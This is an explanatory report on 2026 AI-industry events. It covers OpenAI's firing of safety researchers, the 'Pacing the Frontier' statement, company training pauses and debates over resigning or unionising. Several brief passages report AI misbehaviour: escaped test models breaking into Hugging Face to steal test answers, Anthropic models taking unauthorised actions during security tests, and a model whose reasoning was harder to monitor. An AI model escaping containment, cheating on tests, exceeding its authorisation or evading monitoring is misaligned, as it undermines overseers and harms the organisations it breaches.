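On 1 October, the day after the New York Times story about Brockman, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an independent non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to examine it. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed safety programmes and had coined the term "pacing", which the "Pacing the Frontier" statement used in July.

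OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not specify the violations or link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

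The three replied on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied that they had gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They also denied leaking information for a news article about Astra, published on 1 September, which had raised concerns that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor. Each had a different account of what had gone wrong:

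- Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting and had failed to remove it when she asked. She had opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. He said he had consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

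The next day OpenAI repeated that an investigation had found violations of clear policies. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believed the company had dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

The evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not published its findings, and may be unable to without revealing the information it wants to protect. The letter partly supports the company's side, since Wang accepts that she opened an email she should not have seen, and Balesni accepts that he sent material outside. But the researchers wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while they worked on it. Korbak could therefore have followed the usual practice in good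 faith and still broken a rule that OpenAI considered clear.

Neither side connected the dismissals to Leading the Future, and none of the three was among the named donors to Guardrails. OpenAI had tolerated employees who publicly opposed its president's politics, so the case is poor evidence that the company punishes political dissent. It does show that scarce expertise gives employees limited protection against dismissal. A security guard took Korbak's badge and walked him out even though he had helped investigate why Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, one of the company's most pressing safety problems.

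The dismissals' effect on colleagues depends on what they think happened. The letter warned that if normal conduct in September could lead to dismissal in October, everyone at OpenAI would have to guess what was allowed. Safety researchers would be most affected, because their work often involves discussing unreleased models with outside experts. The three dismissed employees feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors could see. Sam Altman had promised in September to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI denied that it was abandoning its safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

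California's SB 53 may not help employees in this position much, because it does not list outside evaluators such as METR among the recipients of protected reports, even when the company has invited them in.

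## July 2026: the "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In a statement on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to slow AI development in case that became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. About three-quarters of the signers worked for one of those two, so they were publicly agreeing with their employers. Both companies paused some training that summer, mainly because their own models had misbehaved. By December the US government had shown no sign of taking up the request.

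### What the signers wanted

The signers were worried about automated AI research, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to this. Nobody can predict exactly how much it would speed up progress, but the signers saw "a real risk" that capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control them. Governments and companies might then need time to deal with new dangers and strengthen oversight. But each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and no tools exist for slowing everyone down together.

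The signers made one request, that the US government back international work on the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but they did not describe the tools. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that the companies wanted a neutral, government-backed system that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Some experts compared such a system to nuclear arms control.

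Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, co-founded Guidelight. Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, the California safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

The statement came out a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, where two escaped test models had tried to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. The incident made the signers' fears easier to explain, and one Meta engineer said it was why he wanted more time. On 4 June, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code,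 according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

### Who signed

On the evening of 28 July, the AI researcher Andrew Trask worked out what share of staff had signed at three companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published the figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The table shows them alongside *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list of signatories that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved the same day.

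| Company | Signers in the saved copy | Signers counted by Trask | Headcount on LinkedIn | Signing share (Trask) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,054 | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The signer counts are fairly reliable. Trask searched the web page for each company's name, which can count a person twice if their job title also includes it. The saved copy has slightly lower numbers, but people were still signing that day, so any error is small.

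The headcounts are much less reliable. LinkedIn counts people who name a company on their profile. Some of them will have left without updating it, others may be contractors, and employees without a profile are not counted. In February, Axios put OpenAI's workforce at fewer than 10,000. If it was 7,000 in July, the same 350 signers would be 5% of staff.

Another problem with Google's figure is that it compares different groups. Mowshowitz took the 10,219 to be DeepMind's headcount, and it is far too low for Google as a whole. But the 199 signers came from across Google, including at least one from its cloud business, so DeepMind's share was probably below 1.9%. The signers were about 0.1% of Alphabet's nearly 200,000 employees. Trask gave no figure for Meta, where 62 people out of a workforce in the tens of thousands had signed by the time of the saved copy.

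The statement had 1,134 signatures on the day it was published and passed 1,200 on 29 July. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) records 1,324 by 2 August, and the new names included Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence. The list therefore grew by only about a sixth in five days, despite heavy news coverage. The organisers had evidently collected most of the signatures before publication, so nobody faced the usual difficulty of going first on a short public list. But this also means that the public totals cannot show whether early signers drew in later ones.

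Fewer than a quarter of the first-day signers withheld their names, compared with about half of those who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" in February. Many senior staff signed, including OpenAI's chief research officer and head of safety, several Anthropic co-founders, and Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of the base models behind Claude. Mowshowitz noted that far more than 4% of the best-known people in the field had signed. He also thought Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, was conspicuously missing.

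### Whether it was dissent

The day after the statement was published, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow development, according to Axios. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the same need.

Signing carried more weight at Meta. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the discourse of rival labs was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Meta declined to comment on the statement and Google did not immediately respond, according to a CNN report carried by ABC7, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Some Google signers openly criticized their employer. Swante Scholz wrote that he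 worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely.

The share of employees who signed was highest at Anthropic, where the chief executive also signed, and lowest where management stayed silent or disagreed. A protest would produce the opposite pattern. Anthropic may simply attract people who worry about AI, but about 90% of its staff had not signed a mild statement that their chief executive supported. Some may have disagreed with it, and others may never have seen it or may dislike signing things. A low signing share on a letter that management opposes is therefore poor evidence that the other employees are content.

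The dates offer little support for reading the statement as a case of staff influencing their leaders. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by 16 July the heads of the main companies already agreed on the outlines of regulation. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* compared their proposals, which differed in the details. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, like the one that certifies aircraft. Hassabis preferred an industry-funded body under government oversight, starting with voluntary reviews, and Altman proposed an international forum modelled on the UN's nuclear watchdog. Altman's tone changed in late July, but he attributed that to the Hugging Face break-in, which he called the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Staff may still have influenced their leaders earlier and in private, and an OpenAI employee, Jasmine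 Wang, coined the term "pacing".

The other account is that leaders and staff together asked for rules that none of them would adopt alone. Suppose every company would prefer that all of them slow down rather than race, but its greatest fear is being the only one to slow down. Each will then race, however sincerely its executives want a slowdown, until someone outside can make the others slow down too. This explains why a chief executive would sign a petition about something his own company does. It also fits the February letter, whose signers tried to keep Google and OpenAI united against the Pentagon. Nobody could enforce the agreement, and the effort failed within days.

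The second account fits the evidence better, but it leaves out what the employees contributed. Executives who ask for regulation are suspected of wanting to shut out smaller competitors. More than a thousand engineers and researchers are harder to dismiss, although many of them own shares in their companies. One anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that politicians often took talk of AI's capabilities for marketing, and did not realise that people inside the companies were debating whether AI would advance beyond human control in two years or four.

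The statement also showed employees at rival companies what the others thought. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He wanted the companies to start designing those mechanisms before the government got involved. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, hoped coordination would become possible once people at every lab, in both China and the United States, saw that the others also wanted to slow down.

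However, the signers learned only a limited amount about one another, because they had agreed only that the tools should exist. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not consider the current pace dangerous. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. The list does not show how many signers would support slowing down now.

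### The argument over the wording

Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. He called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" but too soft, and went through it clause by clause in comments that Mowshowitz reproduced. The statement opens by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this is "not guaranteed". Soares compared that to engineers promoting a bridge that many experts expected to collapse. He thought the phrase "to realize AI's potential" presented AI as a benefit that needed a little extra care, when its potential included killing everyone.

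Soares's most substantial criticism was of the phrase "address emerging risks". He thought the public would probably take it to mean recent problems, such as models breaking out of tests, whereas many signers meant future systems that could replace humanity. He also doubted that security measures or oversight would do much against a system that could improve itself. He would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He was glad the statement existed and appreciated its clarity about the possibility of automated AI research, but he called it "a far cry from real candor".

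Mowshowitz agreed with much of this and preferred Soares's sentence, but he defended the drafters' choices. He thought a more explicit letter would have attracted fewer and less prominent signers, and that this one struck about the best balance available. The drafters separated preparing to slow down from slowing down, so people who thought a slowdown premature could still sign. They also left out an explicit mention of the threat of extinction and wrote "pace" instead of "pause" or "stop". Mowshowitz thought "stop" would have lost many signatures. He read the reference to "work already underway" as a pitch to the White House, which had begun to control model releases, whereas Soares saw it as an attempt to pretend that the situation was under control.

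Mowshowitz was probably right about the trade-off, since people as far apart as Carroll and Hadfield could both sign. But if softer wording brings in more people, the share of staff who signed partly reflects the wording. Anthropic's 9.8% is nearly twice the share of Google's staff who signed the Maven letter, but the Maven signers asked their own employer to drop a contract, while the statement's signers asked their employers for nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore endorse the statement without giving anything up. OpenAI also signed a letter that month urging the government to support open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such models would make a coordinated slowdown harder to enforce.

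One reader of Mowshowitz's post thought the signers had chosen the wrong target. The reader argued that open letters from employees work when they put pressure on management, as OpenAI's did in 2023, but that this one was aimed at a government that did not want to share control of a military technology. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that such letters are very useful because officials who know little about AI can point to them when they act.

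### Whether any company slowed down

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had temporarily slowed the scaling of its models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other workloads would stay paused until the company had moved them to more secure systems. The new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitored.

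Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own, after its models had taken unauthorised actions during security tests. It had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and had suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, but it began doing so in April, before the statement.

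Roon, a pseudonymous commentator who works at OpenAI and had signed the statement, asked on X whether this was a "Pacing the frontier success story". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that some others in the industry also saw the pauses as a direct result of the statement. OpenAI attributed its pause to the Hugging Face incident, after which it had immediately begun suspending work, and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. It did not credit the statement. Anthropic mentioned the statement when it announced its pause, but as a reason for future coordination. At most, the statement made it easier for both companies to admit that they had slowed down, since each could present caution as something the whole field wanted.

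The pauses weakened one of the statement's premises. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, had objected to it, writing, "It is their company. They could just stop." OpenAI and Anthropic then showed that a company can hold back some training for weeks without an agreement, but not that either could do so for long. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and five days later revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Adler called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

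The companies' leaders went further on 12 September, when Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Within nine hours Musk, Altman and Hassabis had endorsed its direction, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk's company had been missing from the July list, while Meta had 62 signers on it but Zuckerberg did not join the four executives. The chief executives' own views therefore predicted which companies took part better than the number of signatures did. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic earlier that week had also increased the pressure on them.

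Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators offices, badges and lasting access similar to an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. For international agreements, Amodei proposed starting with a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) explained that testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on self-improving AI harder still. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed. None of this committed any company to a particular pace.

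Competition law might also prevent rivals from agreeing to pause. Felstead (2026) warned of this in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, and several of the July signers raised the same problem. On 21 September the Associated Press reported a lawsuit that accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). The government-backed scheme the signers requested could reduce this risk by giving the companies legal permission to cooperate.

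### Washington's answer

In the two months before the statement, the Trump administration had already forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full launch of another. But controlling releases does little to slow automated research, which takes place inside companies before launch.

The administration discouraged the request. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that "we can't pause" because China would not. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also quoted Alex Bores, the New York legislator, who doubted the companies' sincerity. He pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

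The state legislators who sponsored frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California responded more warmly, but on 3 September they called on the labs to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves immediately, with independent verification. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) argued that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump, was less sympathetic. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeals were a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competition.

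The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies had been discussing a joint standards body before Amodei's essay. At the start of December, however, their leaders were still appealing for rules. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), Amodei now proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help develop the next one, and suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. This was far more specific than anything the employees had signed in July. Sacks again called it regulatory capture.

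## Autumn 2026: whether to resign, stay or form a union

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He was one of about 5,000 employees, but his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Several colleagues who stayed in their jobs said publicly that they shared his fears. These choices added to an argument about whether people who think their own work could kill everyone should quit, stay and try to make the technology safer, or organise with their colleagues.

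### What Coxon said

Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge amount of text. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded calm in the press admitted their fear in private.

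He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an interview for Axios, reported that the researcher had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He expected it to do so later, because people under pressure to race have to "cut corners" or skip steps in oversight. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, adds that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He also thought private companies should not decide by themselves whether to build such systems. Whistleblower laws would have done little for him, because they protect reports of specific dangers and his complaint was about the race as a whole.

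Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, after more than two years at OpenAI. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any shares vest, so he left with none. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which answered the common suspicion that talk of extinction is marketing. He still owned shares in OpenAI, a direct rival, but his posts criticised both companies equally.

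Some critics said he had been at Anthropic for just six weeks, but he had been there for four months. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, suggested that false claims about his tenure might have come from an inaccurate AI-generated profile. Four months is still a short time to judge a company, though it is long enough to hear what colleagues say informally.

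### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), replied within an hour and a half that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

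Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected his reply and others. Anna Wang, who had moved to Anthropic from Google DeepMind, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Drake Thomas, also at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival and expected many colleagues to do the same. Alex Turner, who had fought Google's Pentagon contract while at DeepMind, said he had left in June and that Coxon was right about what researchers believed.

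The software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, names two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". They bring the number of named employees to five, or about 0.09% of Anthropic's staff. At OpenAI, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution", and two safety staff members said the companies should slow down.

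Hubinger agreed with less of what Coxon wrote than many readers assumed. He was replying to Coxon's post about what AI staff believe, not to the one that called the companies irresponsible, and he defended Anthropic's efforts. His estimate also covered ten years, while Coxon had written about the end of the decade. Marcus, a long-standing sceptic of the industry's claims, rejected the extinction forecast but valued the posts for showing how people inside the two companies think. Staff are well placed to report what their colleagues fear, but whether the fear is justified is a scientific question, and Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement that nobody can check against past cases.

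According to paddo, Mowshowitz called the replies a preference cascade, much like the ones Kuran described. The description partly fits, since Coxon had described people hiding their fears, a senior colleague spoke up almost at once, and others followed within a day. But six weeks earlier, more than 500 Anthropic employees, including the chief executive, had signed a statement warning that AI might outrun human control, so the opinion was neither secret nor forbidden there. The replies were new in their bluntness. The July statement had left out the word "extinction", and now the head of alignment science had put a number on it.

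### Anthropic's reply and the public response

In its official response, Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Amodei went much further on 13 September, when he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He had published his essay on pacing the day before.

Coxon and Amodei agreed about the danger but not about the remedy. As the blogger paddo points out, Coxon had written that the answer might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", while Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Amodei's position was also close to the belief Coxon attributed to Anthropic's staff, that nobody else would act responsibly. Paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". This is slightly unfair, because although Amodei had not agreed to stop anything,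 he had just promised outside evaluators lasting access to the company.

By 13 September Coxon's opening post had 169 million views, according to paddo. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had reached about 6 million, and that of Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, about 1 million. Coxon had given the Wall Street Journal an interview, which it published 18 minutes before he posted. But press coverage alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and paddo credits the colleagues who confirmed what he said. Zeteo's figures give this some support, since by 10 September Hubinger's reply had 40 million views and the post it was answering had 24 million.

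After the posts, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, though he had already been drafting one, and Senator Ted Cruz called the posts "scary as hell". *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), a TIME cover story, treated the resignation as the event that had drawn public attention to AI safety, and asked whether companies and governments could agree to act. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) objected that Coxon had not told people what to do about the danger. He had mentioned a temporary ban, but not who would impose it or how it would bind China.

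### "Stop unilaterally, raise awareness"

Coxon had acted on the principle that people who think they are helping to build something that could kill everyone should stop and say why. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, opposed this principle in an essay and named it SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes the definition of SURA. It applies to companies, employees and countries that are "alignment-pilled", or convinced that alignment is an urgent and unsolved problem. Under this definition, such a company must stop even if it expects its rivals to continue. Its employees should quit, whether they work on making models more powerful or safer, even if they think their employer is much better than its competitors. A convinced country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even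 if others race on. Alexander says that supporters of SURA have no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

He sorts strategies into Plan A, a global pause in AI development, and Plan C, everything else. He prefers Plan A but doubts it will happen, so most of humanity's chance may depend on how well Plan C goes. Plan C would go better with companies full of people who care about alignment than if those people had all resigned. He also thinks SURA makes Plan A less likely.

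Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's strongest point is that a global pause is unlikely, but he disagrees about what this implies for one person or one company. He accepts that an extreme form of SURA, carried out in full, would damage Plan C. He expects more reasonable forms to help even with Plan C, though he says he is unsure. He also thinks the two sides differ less in practice than they appear to.

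Alexander defined the unilateral pause while arguing against it, which affects how much the argument can settle. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, complains that Alexander attacks a version few people need to defend. In Irving's alternative, one company stops its frontier training runs and moves the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If its example does not persuade others to pause, it resumes training. Most of Alexander's objections do not apply to this version.

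### Replacement and lost influence

When an employee quits over AI risk, the company will try to fill the vacancy. If that takes only weeks, the resignation hardly slows the work. A longer vacancy would slow a project the employee considers dangerous, but it might also let a less careful rival catch up. Opponents of quitting sometimes argue both that one departure makes no difference and that departures let rivals win the race, but these claims depend on opposite assumptions about how hard employees are to replace.

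A better version of the argument is that the company may hire someone equally skilled but less worried. How much this matters depends on the job. Coxon worked on pretraining, so his successor's opinions may have little effect on what the model does, and any delay in replacing him slows the work he feared. If Hubinger left, Anthropic would keep training models with one fewer senior person looking for flaws in them. SURA as Alexander defines it implies that both should quit, but it is much less convincing for Hubinger than for Coxon.

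Staying is supposed to give employees influence, but the record is mixed. OpenAI researchers who stayed appear to have helped shift the company's position on state laws and distance its president from a political fund. Google employees who stayed wrote letters about military contracts for two years and won almost nothing from the company. Management can also end employees' influence by dismissing them, as OpenAI did with three safety researchers in October.

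People who leave keep some influence. Former OpenAI employees gave evidence in court and wrote to attorneys general, which current staff would have found much riskier, but they could no longer withhold their work. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *what if ai safety employees unionised* compared resignation to a nuclear bomb, because employees destroy their bargaining power by using it. The comparison fits a researcher the company badly needs, but someone whose managers have stopped listening may have little bargaining power left to lose.

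### What a resignation tells the public

Supporters of SURA expect resignations to build public demand for a pause. Alexander doubts this, while Mowshowitz answers that quitting a major lab and raising the alarm "obviously works". His reasoning is that outsiders cannot easily tell from words alone whether an employee fears extinction or is advertising a powerful product, but only an employee who fears extinction has much reason to resign and give up unvested shares.

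Coxon's case supports Mowshowitz on attention, but it is an outlier. Two of the three resignations that paddo compares carried much the same warning and reached a few million people at most. Someone who quits in 2027 is unlikely to get 169 million views, and each further resignation is less newsworthy than the last.

The case also complicates the advice to leave. If Coxon's posts spread because serving employees confirmed them, they needed both someone who had resigned and people who had stayed. Had every worried researcher quit in 2024, nobody at Anthropic with Hubinger's standing could have told the public that Coxon was right. But Hubinger had been free to publish his estimate at any time, and far fewer people would probably have read it if it hadn't been linked to a resignation.

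Attention did not quickly lead to a pause, even after the chief executives endorsed pacing. A fair test of the signalling argument would be whether he influenced a later law or agreement, but there had been none by early December.

### Moral responsibility

The arguments so far concern consequences, but some supporters of SURA hold that building something that might kill everyone is wrong in itself, whatever a rival would do instead. Mowshowitz does not base his own ethics on such deontological rules, but he thinks the work plausibly breaks one, and that anyone who continues needs "a damn good reason".

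The rule looks decisive when the risk is high and the benefit to other people is small. It is harder to apply to someone whose work lowers the risk. An alignment researcher at Anthropic contributes to a dangerous project but may also make disaster less likely, just as a doctor who works for a brutal army may save lives. Both are wrong to do their jobs under a rule against taking part, but they may both be acceptable under a rule against causing the harm. Alexander's side therefore has to show that a particular job reduces the danger, not just that the person doing it means well.

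Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) makes a different moral argument. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, summarises Plan C in four steps:

- The careful companies race to build as large a lead as they can.
- Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
- They put all their effort into making one AI safe.
- They release it at the last possible moment before less careful companies catch up.

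Buterin says this is much the same as the openly nationalistic case for racing, because in both, people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate to get there before the bad guys. He argues against Alexander using Alexander's own earlier writing, which praised debate as an "asymmetric weapon", one that works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. A race is symmetric in this sense, because a company wins it by having more chips and better engineers, and a reckless company can believe in its own good intentions as firmly as a careful one.

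Coxon's description of Anthropic illustrates the problem. If staff at every company think only they will act responsibly, they will all race and most of them will be wrong. An employee who relies on this argument needs evidence that a rival's staff could not also cite, such as a safety commitment that has already cost their company money.

Alexander replied that Buterin had misread his priorities. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him as saying his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepted that the companies might fail to agree on a pause. Pace finds Alexander's position deeply distasteful and disputes the analogies Alexander uses to defend backing the lesser of two evils in a race to extinction.

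The world would be safer if everyone followed Buterin's principle, "stop if you think this could kill everyone", but the first people to follow it will be those who already take the danger seriously. Plan C's weakness is that its pause can last only as long as the careful companies' lead. If the nearest careless rival is three months behind, they have three months to solve a problem that Hubinger says they have no plan for. Employees who doubt that three months would be enough have less reason to stay and help secure that lead.

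### Organising from within

Employees can also organise with colleagues instead of resigning or carrying on alone. Alexander argued for unions in November 2026, and the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff takes the same approach of organising inside the companies. This approach fits his objection to SURA, because organised employees keep their jobs, their access and their ability to stop work. It also gives Coxon's sympathisers a stronger way to act than posting their support.

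The case for unions starts from the scarcity of frontier AI researchers. Obsolete's *ai worker power is near its peak* describes their labour as one of the main influences on the industry in the absence of legislation, and treats the DeepMind union campaign in London as a sign that researchers were recognising this influence. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* argues that spreading decisions beyond a few executives would make a company less likely to neglect safety for profit.

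Ordinary technology workers have been losing power over the same period. In *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?* (Blanc, 2026), the organiser JS Tan dates the change to 2022, when higher interest rates made employers less willing to spend on pay and perks. He says many companies also moved to the right politically, partly in reaction to their employees' protests, and deliberately included AI ethics teams in their layoffs. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) names AI and the conduct of the federal immigration agency ICE as new reasons for Silicon Valley's office staff to organise. A union limited to star researchers would be strong but tiny, while one open to everyone would include many people a company could replace.

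### What US labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives employees the right to act together for collective bargaining or "other mutual aid or protection". Lawyers call this concerted activity, and it does not require a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer had acted illegally by firing seven non-union workers who walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop. One person speaking for colleagues or trying to start a group action can also count as concerted activity, but posting a purely personal opinion usually does not.

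The National Labor Relations Act covers most engineers and researchers at private companies. It does not cover independent contractors or supervisors. Congress excluded supervisors in 1947 because it thought employers were entitled to the loyalty of the people who manage for them. A supervisor, whatever their job title, is anyone who can use independent judgement to hire, dismiss, promote, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or whose recommendations on such matters carry real weight.

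Courts also exclude managerial employees, who shape company policy. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled that the university's full-time professors were managerial because they largely controlled its teaching and academic standards. An AI company could argue the same about senior scientists who decide which models to train. The act therefore tends to leave out the people whose dissent has the most effect. Hubinger, as the head of a research area, may well be a supervisor. The act would probably protect a junior colleague who joined others in a complaint, if the subject of the complaint qualified for protection.

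The main difficulty for protests about AI risk is their subject. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) the Supreme Court held that employees may appeal to legislators and the public as well as their employer, provided the appeal concerns their interests as employees. It warned that the connection to those interests can become too weak. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, found it too weak in a 2004 case about two nursing-home employees who called a state hotline about excessive heat. The board decided that they were worried about the residents and not about their own working conditions.

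A researcher who warns of human extinction is also in danger, but no more than everyone else, so a board that denied protection to the nursing-home staff would probably deny it to the researcher too. Harsh public criticism carries a further risk. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their pay dispute. A post that calls an employer reckless without mentioning working conditions looks similar.

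Employees can improve their position by asking for things that affect their jobs, such as a right to refuse an assignment on moral grounds, protection from dismissal for raising concerns, and enough staff and time to test a model properly before launch. Automated AI research is the best issue to raise, because a system that does researchers' work threatens their employment as well as public safety. Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI in their 2023 strike by treating it as a question of credit, pay and jobs.

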